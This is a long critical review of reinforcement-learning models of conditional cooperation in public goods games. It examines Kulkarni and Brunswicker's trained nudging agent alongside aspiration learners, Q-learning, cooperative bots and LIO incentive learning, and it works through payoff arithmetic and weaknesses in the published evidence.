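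Ezaki and colleagues reproduced both patterns. They first placed 100 learners on a grid, where each played the prisoner's dilemma with four neighbors for 25 rounds. The payoff was 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone, and the patterns appeared when A was between those values and β wasn't too small. They got much the same results with other networks and with groups of five in which everyone interacted with everyone else. Ezaki and Masuda (2017) later found in *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* that the model also roughly explains when networks do and don't help people cooperate.

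In the four-player public goods game, the model robustly produced both patterns when β was above about 0.2, A was no higher than 1, and X was between 0.1 and 0.4. Kulkarni and Brunswicker chose A = 1.0 and X = 0.4 for their simulated players, the highest values in those ranges. The patterns still appeared when Ezaki and colleagues replaced up to half of the players with free riders.

Aspiration levels far from these values don't reproduce human behavior. In the prisoner's dilemma with A = −1, every payoff is satisfying and the learners hardly respond to their neighbors. With A = 2, the learners cooperate more often after defecting than after cooperating, which is the reverse of what people do.

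Ezaki and colleagues describe the successful learners as following a noisy version of GRIM, a strategy that cooperates until its partner defects and then defects forever. The main alternative is Pavlov, which repeats its last action after a good payoff and switches after a bad one. Pavlov is good at restoring cooperation between two players because mutual defection dissatisfies both, so both switch to cooperating. Pavlov-like learning requires an aspiration level above the payoff for mutual defection. A GRIM-like learner's aspiration level is below that payoff, so mutual defection satisfies it and it tends to keep defecting.

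The argument for GRIM is by elimination. A moody person keeps cooperating after mutual cooperation and stops after cooperating alone, so their aspiration level must be between those two payoffs. After defecting, they make the same next move whether or not their partner cooperated. They would switch to cooperation in both cases only if neither payoff from defecting satisfied them. But defecting against a cooperator gives the highest payoff in the game, which must satisfy anyone who is satisfied with mutual cooperation. So they must keep defecting and be satisfied with both payoffs.

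Ezaki and colleagues suggest, without direct evidence, that people may have evolved to act more like GRIM players than Pavlov players to protect themselves. Against a permanent defector, a Pavlov player cooperates every other round, while a GRIM player is exploited only once. The researchers also found that a noisy GRIM strategy without learning doesn't produce the patterns of conditional cooperation, so gradual adjustment matters too.

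In the model's equations, the others' contributions affect a learner only through its earnings, and its aspiration level never changes. Kulkarni and Brunswicker describe their simulated players as guided by a descriptive norm, meaning what people take others to be doing, but nothing in the equations corresponds to one. If an outsider paid the learner 0.4 for every token the others failed to give, it would behave exactly as it does in a generous group.

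### A rule that players adjust

Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *Learning dynamics explains human behaviour in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, had already linked moody conditional cooperation to the Bush-Mosteller model, but in a different way. Their players start out with a moody rule and learn its settings. A player that defected in the last round cooperates with probability q. A player that cooperated does so again with probability px + r, where x is the share of its neighbors who cooperated. (Here p is the slope of the response, not an intended contribution.)

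They gave 1,000 simulated players random values for these settings and tried several ways of updating them. When players copied others, cooperation generally depended on the shape of the network, which it doesn't with people. When players calculated the best response to what their neighbors had just done, everyone ended up defecting. Only reinforcement learning led to stable settings close to those estimated from experiments. On every network, about 30% of players cooperated, and this fell to 25% when a fifth of the population always defected.

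The two explanations differ on which payoffs people find satisfying. Cimini and Sánchez got their best results with an aspiration level halfway between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, where a learner behaves like Pavlov. When they set it below the payoff for mutual defection, as Ezaki and colleagues do, players who met at random all ended up defecting. Cimini and Sánchez call such a low level "at least questionable."

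Ezaki and colleagues reply that Cimini and Sánchez built moody conditional cooperation into their model. In that model p and r eventually become equal, so the chance of cooperating again becomes r(x + 1). This rises with the neighbors' cooperation unless r is zero, in which case the player always defects. Moody conditional cooperation is therefore the only possible result apart from complete defection. The criticism is fair about the origin of moodiness, but Cimini and Sánchez also asked which settings would last and how much cooperation they would support, and the built-in rule didn't determine either.

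### Testing the model on people

*Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior* (Horita, Takezawa and colleagues, 2017) tested the learning model on 200 students at Hokkaido University. Each student played 20 rounds of a public goods game and 20 of a four-player prisoner's dilemma, without knowing the number of rounds in advance. Half kept the same three partners throughout each game, and half got new partners every round. In the public goods game, each student had 25 yen per round, and the multiplier was 1.6, as in the simulations.

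The researchers compared four models of how much a person gives:

- Plain conditional cooperation depends only on what the others gave in the previous round.
- Moody conditional cooperation also takes into account what the person gave.
- The Bush-Mosteller model is the aspiration learning rule described above.
- The Roth-Erev model keeps a running score for every possible contribution, based on what it has earned, and favors those with high scores.

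The table shows how well each model fitted the public goods game. The scores are Akaike information criterion values, which fall with a closer fit and rise with extra parameters, so lower scores are better.

| Model | Same partners | New partners every round |
|---|---|---|
| Plain conditional cooperation | 1,316 | 757 |
| Moody conditional cooperation | 715 | −160 |
| Bush-Mosteller | 820 | −218 |
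| Roth-Erev | 745 | −222 |

Plain conditional cooperation fitted much worse than the other three, which had similar average squared errors. In the prisoner's dilemma, both learning models fitted better than the moody rule, whether or not partners changed. But the moody rule fitted best in public goods games with fixed partners, the situation that Kulkarni and Brunswicker simulate.

The close scores are unsurprising because a player's earnings depend only on their own contribution and the others' total, so a model can calculate that total from the player's contribution and earnings. The moody rule and the learning models therefore use nearly the same information in different forms. To tell them apart, experimenters have to hide one kind of information, as Burton-Chellew and Guérin did in the dispute over confusion. Horita and colleagues instead showed every player the whole group's contributions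 and earnings. Izquierdo and colleagues point out that simple reinforcement learning is most plausible when people know only their own payoff.

Plain conditional cooperation may also have fit the data worse because a single set of parameters was used for all 100 people in each condition. Some people are consistently more generous than others, and a model that includes a person's past behavior can capture this, while the plain rule can't. A group of ordinary conditional cooperators with different levels of generosity could therefore look like moody conditional cooperators when their data are pooled.

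### Two results that don't fit the simulations

The aspiration level that best fitted the students was below the lowest payoff they could get. That payoff was 10 yen, for someone who gave all 25 yen while the others gave nothing, and it corresponds to 0.4 in the simulations. According to the fitted model, the students were therefore satisfied with every payoff, and its size affected only how strongly they repeated their previous choice. Contributions can still fall in such a model because low givers earn more than high givers in the same group and so settle into their habit faster, but high givers never cut back out of disappointment.

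This fits neither theory about aspirations. Cimini and Sánchez's theory requires players to be unhappy with mutual defection, and the GRIM explanation requires them to be unhappy when they cooperate alone. The students were apparently unhappy with neither, which is psychologically implausible. A more modest reading is that people tend to keep doing what they were doing, and the Bush-Mosteller formula represents this tendency as a very low aspiration level.

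Given this result, simulations that set A near 1 may exaggerate how much a generous partner helps people who are already giving. Suppose a learner gives 0.6 tokens, two of its partners give nothing, and β is 0.4. With A = 1, the learner lowers its intended contribution to 0.51 if its last partner also gives nothing, but raises it to 0.61 if that partner gives a full token. With A = 0.3, the learner raises its intended contribution either way, to 0.65 without the token and 0.72 with it. At this lower A, the token makes about a third less difference, and there is no decline for it to prevent.

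The other awkward result is that students who had given half of their money or less also gave more after their partners had given more. The correlation was 0.33 with fixed partners and 0.21 with new partners every round. Some of this probably comes from the general decline in giving, since low givers and their partners both gave more in the early rounds. But in the earlier network experiments, people who had just defected responded weakly, if at all, to their neighbors' cooperation. Horita and colleagues found that a student's previous contribution mainly raised or lowered their overall level of giving, although with fixed partners high givers also responded more strongly to what their partners gave.

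In Kulkarni and Brunswicker's simulations, players who gave less than 0.4 generally gave little again, whatever the rest of the group did. The update rule can even make a learner give less after a partner is generous. For example, a learner might give 0.2 while two partners give nothing. It then raises its intended contribution to 0.24 if the third partner also gives nothing, but lowers it to 0.18 if that partner gives a full token, because giving little has just earned a high payoff. Horita and colleagues report that simulations with their fitted models gave patterns consistent with the students' behavior, so the model can produce a rising line for low givers across a whole group, even though it lowers the intended contribution of each satisfied low giver.

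If real low givers respond to generosity, the trap is easier to escape than the simulations suggest. A partner could get people to cooperate after a bad start, so the first few rounds would matter less. The two errors have opposite effects, and the students' data don't show which is larger.

### Learners that watch their neighbors

Aspiration learners can't see what others do and don't think ahead. *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (Ku, Ou and colleagues, 2026) removes both restrictions. In its model, 2,500 learners on a grid play the prisoner's dilemma, and each sees how many of its neighbors cooperated in the last round. The share of learners that prefer cooperation rises steadily with the share of cooperating neighbors. Cooperation is highest when learners have about three neighbors, though even then most learners prefer to defect most of the time.

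Q-learners, by contrast, become conditional because they give weight to future rewards. The discount factor sets how much next round's reward counts compared with this round's. At 0.9 some cooperation survives, but at 0.7 or below it practically disappears. An aspiration learner gives future rewards no weight and can still end up cooperating. Ku and colleagues ran their simulations for two million rounds, while the students in Hokkaido showed conditional behavior within 20. Q-learning may describe habits that people bring to an experiment, but it can't be how they form those habits during one.

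The strategy a Q-learner learns depends heavily on its partners. In *Catalytic evolution of cooperation in a population with behavioural bimodality* (2024), some players use tit-for-tat, copying what their partner did last. Q-learners with no tit-for-tat neighbors prefer to defect in every situation. Those with one begin to cooperate, and those with two or more always prefer to cooperate.

In *Evolution of cooperation in a bimodal mixture of conditional cooperators*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2025) mixed Q-learners with players who cooperate only if enough of those around them do. Q-learners on their own cooperated about 47% of the time. When a modest share of the population required three cooperators, the Q-learners cooperated more, apparently because doing so got those players to cooperate too. When too many players required three, the Q-learners could no longer get them to cooperate,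 and cooperation fell. When the added players always cooperated, the Q-learners cooperated less than they had on their own, because they learned that cooperating was unnecessary. Such partners have a different effect on an aspiration learner that is already cooperating, which they encourage to continue.

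## An agent that learns to raise others' contributions by contributing

Kulkarni and Brunswicker tested whether a program could discover by trial and error how to get aspiration learners to contribute more. The program, which they call a nudging agent, plays with three of these learners, and nothing distinguishes it from them. They also call the program a social planner, although it plays the game instead of managing it from outside.

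### Two rewards that ignore the agent's own payoff

The agent observes the players' contributions and picks one of 101 amounts, from 0 to 1 token in steps of 0.01. Kulkarni and Brunswicker trained two versions with different rewards:

reward for total = the three learners' contributions in that round, added together

reward for share = number of learners that gave more than 0.5, divided by 4

The second formula divides by four although it counts only three learners, so the highest possible reward in a round is 0.75. This doesn't affect what the agent learns, because scaling every reward by the same factor leaves the best policy unchanged.

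In principle, the two rewards encourage different changes in the learners. If a learner goes from 0.45 to 0.55, the first reward rises by only 0.1, but the second rises by the most that one learner can add. If a learner goes from 0.6 to 1, the first reward rises by 0.4 and the second doesn't change.

Neither formula includes the agent's own payoff, so the agent could give away all 25 of its tokens without lowering its reward, and giving is worthwhile if it raises that reward even slightly.

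The four players choose at the same time, so a token the agent gives in round 1 can't change what the learners contribute until round 2, and a token it gives in round 25, the last round, can't change their contributions at all. Kulkarni and Brunswicker set the discount factor to 1, so a learner's contribution in the last round counts as much as one in round 2. The agent therefore has a strong incentive to contribute early if the effect on the learners lasts.

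Training took 4 million steps, in 1,000 batches of 4,000. It isn't clear how many games this was. If a step is one round, it was 160,000 games, but Kulkarni and Brunswicker also describe a step as a whole game, which would make it 4 million. The average reward rose during training for both versions. Each trained agent then played 10,000 games with three learners. For comparison, groups of four learners played another 10,000 games without an agent.

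### A small gain

Groups with an agent did better on both measures.

| Measure | Four learners | Agent rewarded for total | Agent rewarded for share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total contributions per game | 36.995 | 40.035 | 40.268 |
| Change | – | +8.22% | +8.85% |
| Share of contributions above 0.5 | 0.491 | 0.552 | 0.56 |
| Change | – | +12.42% | +14.87% |

The changes in the last row are relative. In absolute terms, an agent raised the share of high contributions by 6 or 7 percentage points. (The 14.87% implies a share of about 0.564, which Kulkarni and Brunswicker presumably rounded.)

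They compared the groups with a Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the games and checks whether those from one group tend to rank higher. The differences from the baseline are highly significant, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁴ for the total in games with the first agent, but the p-value is that small mostly because they ran so many games. With 10,000 games in each group, it corresponds to a random game with the agent having a higher total than a random game without it about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the agent had no effect.

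The two agents didn't differ significantly in the total (p = 0.766) or the share (p = 0.139). Even a clear difference would have been weak evidence about which reward is better, because Kulkarni and Brunswicker report only one trained agent for each. Reinforcement learning can produce quite different policies when the same training is repeated from a different random start. Playing 10,000 games measures one trained policy precisely, but not how much policies vary between training runs.

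### Giving early

Both agents gave much more than an ordinary learner during the first seven rounds or so. After that they gave less, but still more than an ordinary learner. The other players' contributions began to rise noticeably around round 10, after the agents had cut back.

Kulkarni and Brunswicker plotted how often the learners gave each amount in each round, which showed a split that doesn't appear in these averages. The learners tended either to start low and go lower, in what the researchers call "doom loops," or to climb toward a full token. Groups of four learners leaned toward the low path, but when a group included an agent, more of its learners ended up on the high one. Learners grouped with an agent were more likely to follow a high contribution with another, and less likely to follow a low one with another.

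Kulkarni and Brunswicker conclude that the agents established a norm of giving, which the learners then maintained by themselves. But part of the rise after round 10 may come from averaging alone. A learner on the low path soon reaches the bottom, where random variation keeps its average contribution at about 0.16, and it can't lower the group's average any further. Learners on the high path can still increase their contributions, so the average turns upward even if the agent no longer has any effect.

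### One round, step by step

Suppose two learners intend to give 0.5, a third intends to give 0.2, and all three give what they intended. The table shows what the agent's token does in this case, using the learning rule as Ezaki and colleagues published it, with Kulkarni and Brunswicker's settings.

| | Agent gives 1 | Agent gives 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Each player's share of the pool | 0.88 | 0.48 |
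| Payoff of a learner that gave 0.5 | 1.38 | 0.98 |
| Its new intended contribution | 0.575 | 0.496 |
| Payoff of the learner that gave 0.2 | 1.68 | 1.28 |
| Its new intended contribution | 0.147 | 0.178 |

The token pays each learner 0.4 regardless of what that learner did, which reinforces what each is already doing. It moves the two contributors from mild dissatisfaction to clear satisfaction, so they raise their intended contributions instead of lowering them slightly. The low giver was already satisfied and becomes more so, which makes it give even less.

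The trade is good in this group. The three learners' intended contributions for the next round total 1.30 tokens if the agent was generous and 1.17 if it wasn't. The net effect depends on how many contributors there are. The next table shows the same calculation for groups in which some learners gave 0.5 and the rest gave 0.2.

| Learners that gave 0.5 | Intended total after agent gives 0 | Intended total after agent gives 1 |
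|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.56 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

When there are three contributors, a token from the agent raises contributions in the next round by about a quarter of a token. It raises them very little when there is one contributor, and lowers them when there are none.

Both tables assume that learners give exactly what they intend. In the simulations, contributions vary randomly around the intended amount, which weakens both effects. A learner that intends to give 0.2 gives at least 0.4 about one time in five, and if the agent is generous in that round, the learner's intended contribution jumps. On average, a group of low givers loses only about 0.03 tokens from the agent's giving the token, compared with 0.09 in the table, and a group of three contributors gains about 0.09, compared with 0.24.

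This helps explain why early giving matters. The learners' first contributions are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, so on average 60% are at or above the threshold of 0.4. All three learners start below it in only about 6% of groups. The agent doesn't know what kind of group it has joined, but the odds strongly favor giving. Many contributors are also near the middle at this point, so their contributions could still rise or fall, and they have plenty of room to rise.

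The effect builds over several rounds. The example below uses the same two contributors and one low giver, again without random variation, with an agent that gives everything or nothing for seven rounds.

| Intended contribution in round | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each contributor, agent gives 1 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Low giver, agent gives 1 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
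| Each contributor, agent gives 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Low giver, agent gives 0 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

By round 8, the three learners with the generous agent intend to give a total of 1.6 tokens, compared with just under 1 in the other group. Two of them have become reliable contributors, and the third is practically a free rider. An agent that only tried to raise the average would produce this inequality, and its reward would not reflect the problem.

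### Why the agent gives less later

Kulkarni and Brunswicker explain that once the learners have taken over, the agents can reduce their contributions while still benefiting from the norm. A selfish player might well do that, but these agents gain nothing by keeping a token, so they had no reason to give less once their giving had established the norm.

The rule suggests how little the agent needs to give. A contributor stays satisfied if the others together give at least one and a half times what it gives. Three learners that all give the same amount meet this condition without help, so the agent could stop giving. In the group with two contributors and a low giver, the contributors need about 0.39 tokens from the agent in round 8. If the agent gave nothing from then on, they would become dissatisfied and drift back to giving about 0.4 tokens each by round 25. A lone contributor needs even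 more from the agent.

So an agent that cut its giving to half a token after round 7 would do little damage in most groups, but that doesn't explain why training produced the cut.

One possible reason is that the trained agents learned to give fully in groups of contributors and little in groups of low givers. A plot averaged across all groups would then show a decline once the groups had separated, even if the agent never cut back among contributors. Another possibility is that the agents had no strong preference. When the learners have settled near 0 or 1, the agent's contribution barely affects its reward, so training gives it little guidance and its choices may end up in the middle. In the last round, its contribution doesn't affect its reward at all.

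The published averages can't distinguish between these explanations. Plotting the agent's contributions separately for high and low groups would distinguish them, and would also show whether the agent learned to respond to its group or just to follow a schedule of giving a lot first and less later.

### Problems with the evidence

The most basic uncertainty is whether the totals include the agent's own contributions. Kulkarni and Brunswicker describe them as the total contributions in a game. If that includes the agent's, the gain might come entirely from the agent giving more. An agent that gave a full token instead of half a token in each of seven rounds would add 3.5 tokens by itself, which is more than the reported gain of 3.0 tokens for one agent and 3.3 for the other.

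The numbers fit better if they cover only the three learners, as the rewards and one of the published plots do. If the baseline total covered four players, the average contribution would be 0.37 tokens, with 49% of contributions above 0.5. The contributions above 0.5 would then have to average less than 0.6, which is hard to reconcile with learners whose contributions climb toward a full token.

With three learners, the maximum over 25 rounds is 75 tokens. On this reading, the agents raised contributions from about 49% of the maximum to 53% or 54%. If a learner on the high path gives an average of 0.8 tokens per round and one on the low path gives 0.2, that gain would be equivalent to moving about one learner in 15 from the low path to the high one.

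The gain also probably wouldn't be worth it to a selfish agent. Three extra tokens from the others would make up for at most two extra tokens from the agent, and this agent probably gave more than that in the first seven rounds alone. The group still comes out ahead, but partly at the agent's expense.

The misprint in the learning rule substantially changes the worked example. Under the printed formulas, a full token from the agent would lower the low giver's intended contribution from 0.2 to about −0.012. Generosity would do this learner four times as much harm, and the token's total benefit in the next round would fall from 0.13 to 0.04. To check whether the program contained the same error, readers would have to request the code from Kulkarni and Brunswicker. Their results also give exactly the same p-value, 1.318 × 10⁻⁵⁸, for two different comparisons. One is probably a copying error,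 but it wouldn't change any conclusion.

The check on whether the learners resemble people is also weak. Kulkarni and Brunswicker compare a plot of how their learners respond to others' contributions with one from Ezaki and colleagues. The two look similar, but the players in the earlier plot were simulated too. A much lower aspiration level fitted the students in Horita and colleagues' study, and at that level contributors would not need a generous partner to keep them from cutting back.

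All three learners in every group follow the same rule with the same settings. Kulkarni and Brunswicker acknowledge that real groups also contain free riders and unconditional cooperators. The satisfaction condition suggests that an agent could still help a group with free riders, though nobody has simulated this with a trained agent. With one permanent free rider, two learners can both give a full token and stay satisfied as long as the agent gives half a token. With two free riders, the agent would have to give everything to keep one learner satisfied while giving two-thirds of a token.

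Kulkarni and Brunswicker describe the result in terms of norms and suggest that it offers practical insights for policymakers. But their learners respond only to earnings, so the agent's token works like a payment of 0.4 to each of them. With people, hiding individual contributions should weaken the agent's influence if it works through norms, but should make no difference if it works through payments.

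The trained agents have never played with people. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) reports an experiment with a similar group, three people and one programmed player, but that player didn't learn its strategy by trying to raise the others' contributions. Kulkarni and Brunswicker don't seem to have published a revised version of their paper or a direct follow-up.

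### Would an agent that always gives do as well?

The experiment lacks an obvious comparison with an agent that gives its whole token in every round, which needs no training and takes one line of code. By the arithmetic above, this agent would do well in groups with two or three contributors and slightly worse than a more selective agent among low givers. It might achieve most or all of the 8% gain. Without this test, we can't tell how much the 4 million training steps contributed.

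Researchers have tried unconditionally generous agents in other simulated groups, and the results depend on how the other players learn. In *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, Hintze and Adami (2024) simulated an evolving population in which each player has a fixed chance of contributing, and players that earn more leave more copies of themselves in the next generation. When they replaced some of the players with agents that always contributed, the evolved players contributed no more than before, no matter how many agents there were. Total contributions rose only by what the agents put in.

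Evolution responds to differences in payoff. An agent that always gives raises the payoffs of contributors and free riders equally, so free riders keep their advantage. An aspiration learner responds instead to the level of its own payoff, and a steady gift can raise a contributor's payoff from just below its aspiration level to just above. The success of an early, generous agent therefore depends on the assumption that the others respond to payoff levels.

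When players copy each other, the effect of cooperative bots depends on how the players choose whom to copy. *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks* (Si, He and colleagues, 2024) simulates players who face a prisoner's dilemma and sometimes imitate another player, alongside bots that cooperate 90% of the time and never change. If players imitate almost at random, the bots help because they give players more cooperators to copy. If players nearly always imitate whoever earned more, and anyone can meet anyone, the bots make no difference and all the players end up defecting.

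On a grid where each player meets only eight neighbors, strict imitation can make the bots harmful. Cooperators there often survive by forming clusters, and in two of the three versions that Si and colleagues tried, adding bots reduced cooperation among ordinary players where it would have survived without bots. When the dilemma was too severe for cooperation to survive unaided, bots helped a little, but cooperation stayed below 10% even when half the population were bots. In the third version, where each player cooperates with its own probability and earns the payoff from the action it takes, the bots helped.

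Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, put always-giving agents among language models in a public goods game. Groups of ten played for ten rounds, with a return of 0.3 on every token and wealth that carried over between rounds. The models were GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which newer models have since replaced. Without any always-giving agents, the models started by contributing about 55% of their wealth, and this share fell by about 3 percentage points per round. Adding one such agent almost stopped the decline, and with two, contributions rose by about 1 point per round. Showing the players what each individual gave, instead of only the average, helped about as much as adding one always-giving agent.

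This comes closer to what Kulkarni and Brunswicker were looking for than their own result does, and it took no training. But the effect depended on the agents' presence. In an added eleventh round, Hu and colleagues told each model that it was now playing once with nine strangers. Models that had spent ten rounds with generous agents gave no more on average than the others. Even while the generous agents were present, the models in their groups gave less, relative to what they expected from the rest of the group, than models in groups without generous agents. Hu and colleagues call this a moral hazard, because the agents' guaranteed contributions made it safer to hold back.

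Language models may not behave like people, and these models read a description of the game instead of learning slowly from payoffs. The eleventh round would still be useful in any test of a nudging agent. Kulkarni and Brunswicker's agents stayed for the whole game, so we can't tell from their results whether the learners would have kept giving if the agent had left. In their model, three well-matched contributors should keep giving, while a group of two contributors and a low giver should slowly stop.

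### Agents that respond to what others do

An agent that matches others' contributions rewards only contributors, while one that always contributes also rewards free riders. Matching was the policy that worked for Hintze and Adami. When the agents around a player copied that player's chance of contributing, the evolved players contributed at much lower multipliers than before.

The condition is simple. Suppose a player has k partners, and a fraction ρ of them are mimics. When the player gives a token, the mimics give ρk tokens too, so the player's decision really adds 1 + ρk tokens to the pool. Giving pays if its share of those tokens is worth at least the one it gave up, which requires

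multiplier ≥ (k + 1) / (1 + ρk)

With no mimics, the threshold is the usual one, the size of the group. If all the partners are mimics, any multiplier above 1 is enough. For four players and a multiplier of 1.6, half of each player's partners have to be mimics for a contribution to break even. With one mimic among the three partners, a player gets back 0.8 for each token contributed, which is twice the usual 0.4 but still a loss.

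A single agent in a real group would have a harder time than Hintze and Adami's mimics. The mimics copy one central player, but an agent with three partners makes only one contribution and can't match each partner separately. If it matched their average, one more token from a partner would raise its contribution by only a third of a token, and the partner would get back about 0.53 tokens. The mimics also act in the same round as the player they copy, as if they knew the decision in advance. A real agent would have to respond a round later or predict what its partners will do.

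Hintze and Adami also let each player set the agents' behavior. Players kept free riding themselves, but they evolved to make the agents around them contribute, because only the agents had to give anything up.

The study contains no evidence about greed in people, because its players were programs whose only trait was a probability of contributing. The university's announcement of the study, *Can AI make society less selfish?* (Kish, 2026), nonetheless describes AI agents that "override natural human greed."

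Matching might work well with aspiration learners too. An agent that gave a lot in groups of contributors and little in groups of low givers would make the better choice in both by the one-round calculation. An agent that only copies wouldn't help a group that starts badly, but one that gives fully for the first few rounds and then starts matching could raise undecided learners' contributions. Kulkarni and Brunswicker's agents may have learned something like this, but the published averages don't show it.

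Agents can also respond selectively by using reputation. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes an agent called COOPER, which learns both how to act and how to rate other agents. In the experiment closest to Kulkarni and Brunswicker's, a single COOPER agent joined a network of ten whose other members followed a fixed rule that takes reputation into account. Without COOPER, those agents would all have ended up defecting. COOPER learned to cooperate with them, and they began to cooperate in return. It then gave them better ratings, which led them to cooperate with each other too.

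An agent that can only contribute can't take that last step. Kulkarni and Brunswicker's agent can make giving more satisfying for everybody at once, but it can't tell one learner that another deserves a chance. The COOPER experiment still supports their basic idea that one trained agent can sometimes move a group out of a bad equilibrium. It doesn't show that people would respond to the ratings as the agents did, because the agents followed a rule the researchers wrote.

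More agents aren't always better. Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, worked out how many bots a network should contain when ordinary members play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbors and copy those who earn more. One kind of bot rewards cooperators and gives defectors nothing. For this kind, the smallest share of bots that makes cooperation more common than defection in the long run is

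minimum share = ((c/b) × k − 1) / (k − 1)

where c is the cost of cooperating, b is the benefit to the partner and k is the number of neighbors. In their main example, each member has four neighbors and cooperating costs 29% of the benefit it brings, so about 5% of the network have to be bots.

Fu and colleagues found that even neutral bots, which give nothing to anyone, could help, although in the same example they have to make up about 17% of the network. They occupy positions from which a defector might otherwise have exploited a cooperator. Too many bots of either kind separate cooperators from each other, and the benefit disappears. In simulations of this example, cooperation peaked when bots made up 40% to 50% of the network.

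The calculation applies to large networks where imitation is only weakly tied to payoffs, so those percentages don't apply to a group of four that learns from its own earnings. In Kulkarni and Brunswicker's groups, the agent is always one player in four. Adding a second agent would leave one fewer learner to influence, but the two agents could together give two tokens, enough to satisfy even a learner that gives its whole token while the other learner gives nothing.

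## Nudges, incentives and anticipating how others learn

Kulkarni and Brunswicker call their agent's contributions nudges, meaning indirect ways of getting others to cooperate. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularized the word in their 2008 book *Nudge*, use it more narrowly. They define a nudge as an aspect of how a choice is presented that predictably changes what people do, without removing any options or significantly changing their economic incentives. It must also be easy and cheap to avoid. Moving the salad to the front of a cafeteria counter fits this definition, but taxing the fries doesn't because it raises their price.

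Whether the agent's giving qualifies depends mostly on the condition about incentives. A token from the agent pays each of the other players 0.4 whether or not they give, and giving a token still costs them 0.6, so their incentives within a round stay the same.

The others' incentives can change across rounds if the agent's later contributions depend on what they gave earlier. For example, an agent that contributes the others' average from the previous round lowers their net cost of giving a token from 0.6 to about 0.47. This agent runs an incentive scheme through its contributions alone.

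Whether Kulkarni and Brunswicker's agents nudge others depends on whether their giving responds to what the others give, which the published averages don't show. An agent changes the others' incentives if it keeps giving in generous groups and stops in stingy ones, but not if it gives a lot for seven rounds and then cuts back whatever they do.

Nudges usually work through attention, habit or information, but the simulated learners respond only to what they earn, so only the 0.4 influences them. They also can't decline it. The agent's example might be a nudge in the ordinary sense for people who can see what it gave.

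### Examples, payments and punishments

An agent with more power could pay the players who give or fine those who don't. The table shows how each approach would affect another player in one round of the four-player game.

| What the agent does | Effect on a player who gives | Effect on a player who keeps | Net cost of giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Gives its token | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0.6 |
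| Pays 0.6 to each player who gives | +0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Fines each player who keeps 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |

With a payment or fine slightly above 0.6, even a selfish player does best by giving, but the agent must keep paying for as long as the others cooperate. A selfish agent would lose, because each token it pays another player to give costs it 0.6 and returns only 0.4. If two players split the payment, each would pay 0.3 and receive 0.4, so both would gain, although each would prefer that the other paid it all.

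A fine costs nothing once everybody contributes, because nobody is fined. Until then, it makes free riders worse off, and in most experiments the punisher also pays to impose it.

An agent that can only choose whether to contribute its token can punish another player only by withholding it. A player who keeps a token once gains 0.6 and then loses 0.4 in every round that the agent withholds, so the agent would have to withhold for two rounds to leave that player worse off. The other two players would each lose the same amount, even if they had contributed everything. In a two-player game, withholding hurts only the player who defected. Most research on learning to influence other learners uses two-player games, so its successes may not carry over to a group of four.

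### Learning what to pay

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents LIO (learning to incentivize others), a method that lets agents reward each other and learn for themselves what to reward.

Ordinary reinforcement learning isn't well suited to learning to pay others for cooperating. A payment changes the recipient's behavior only after the recipient has learned from it, which may take many games, while the payer's algorithm counts only rewards from the same game. When Yang and colleagues gave ordinary learners the option to pay, the learners sometimes used it well, but results varied widely between runs.

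A LIO agent has a policy for playing and a separate incentive function, which sets how much it pays for each thing the others might do. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play a game and pay each other.
2. Each agent updates its policy, counting the payments it received as part of its reward.
3. The agents play again with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function in whatever direction would have raised its own earnings in the second game.

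The last step relies on the chain rule from calculus:

effect of a payment on the payer's earnings = effect of the payment on the recipient's new policy × effect of that policy on the payer's earnings

The method computes the first factor by differentiating through the recipient's learning step. It treats the recipient's update as a formula and calculates how the result would change if the incentive were slightly larger.

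A prisoner's dilemma shows how this works. These are the payoffs to one player:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | −1 | −3 |
| Player defects | 0 | −2 |

Cooperating always costs a player 1 and gains the partner 2. Let θ be the recipient's chance of cooperating, and suppose the payer offers C for cooperating and D for defecting. After one learning step,

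new θ = θ + step size × (C − D − 1)

Without payments, a recipient that cooperates half the time and has a step size of 0.1 lowers its chance of cooperating to 0.4 in one update. If the payer offers 1.5 for cooperating and nothing for defecting, that chance rises to 0.55 instead. The recipient's cooperation is always worth 2 to the payer, so the payer's updates keep raising the payment for cooperating and lowering the payment for defecting. Yang and colleagues use this to prove that two LIO agents will end up cooperating.

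The proof leaves out the cost of paying, as does the experiment with this game, where an agent could pay up to 3 per action at no cost to itself. An agent that bore the full cost could still gain in this game, since it could buy cooperation worth 2 for slightly more than 1, but a lone payer in the four-player game could not.

Over 20 runs, pairs of LIO agents came close to full cooperation. When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner, the learner cooperated and the LIO agent defected. The LIO agent's payments may have left the learner better off than mutual defection would have, but they were not deducted from either agent's rewards.

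The method also worked in Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if somebody clears waste from a river. One agent became a cleaner, while the other picked almost all the apples and paid the first to clean. Payments were nearly free here too, because the payer's training counted only one ten-thousandth of each payment as a cost. Yang and colleagues found that setting this fraction too high drove payments to zero before the agents learned what payments could do.

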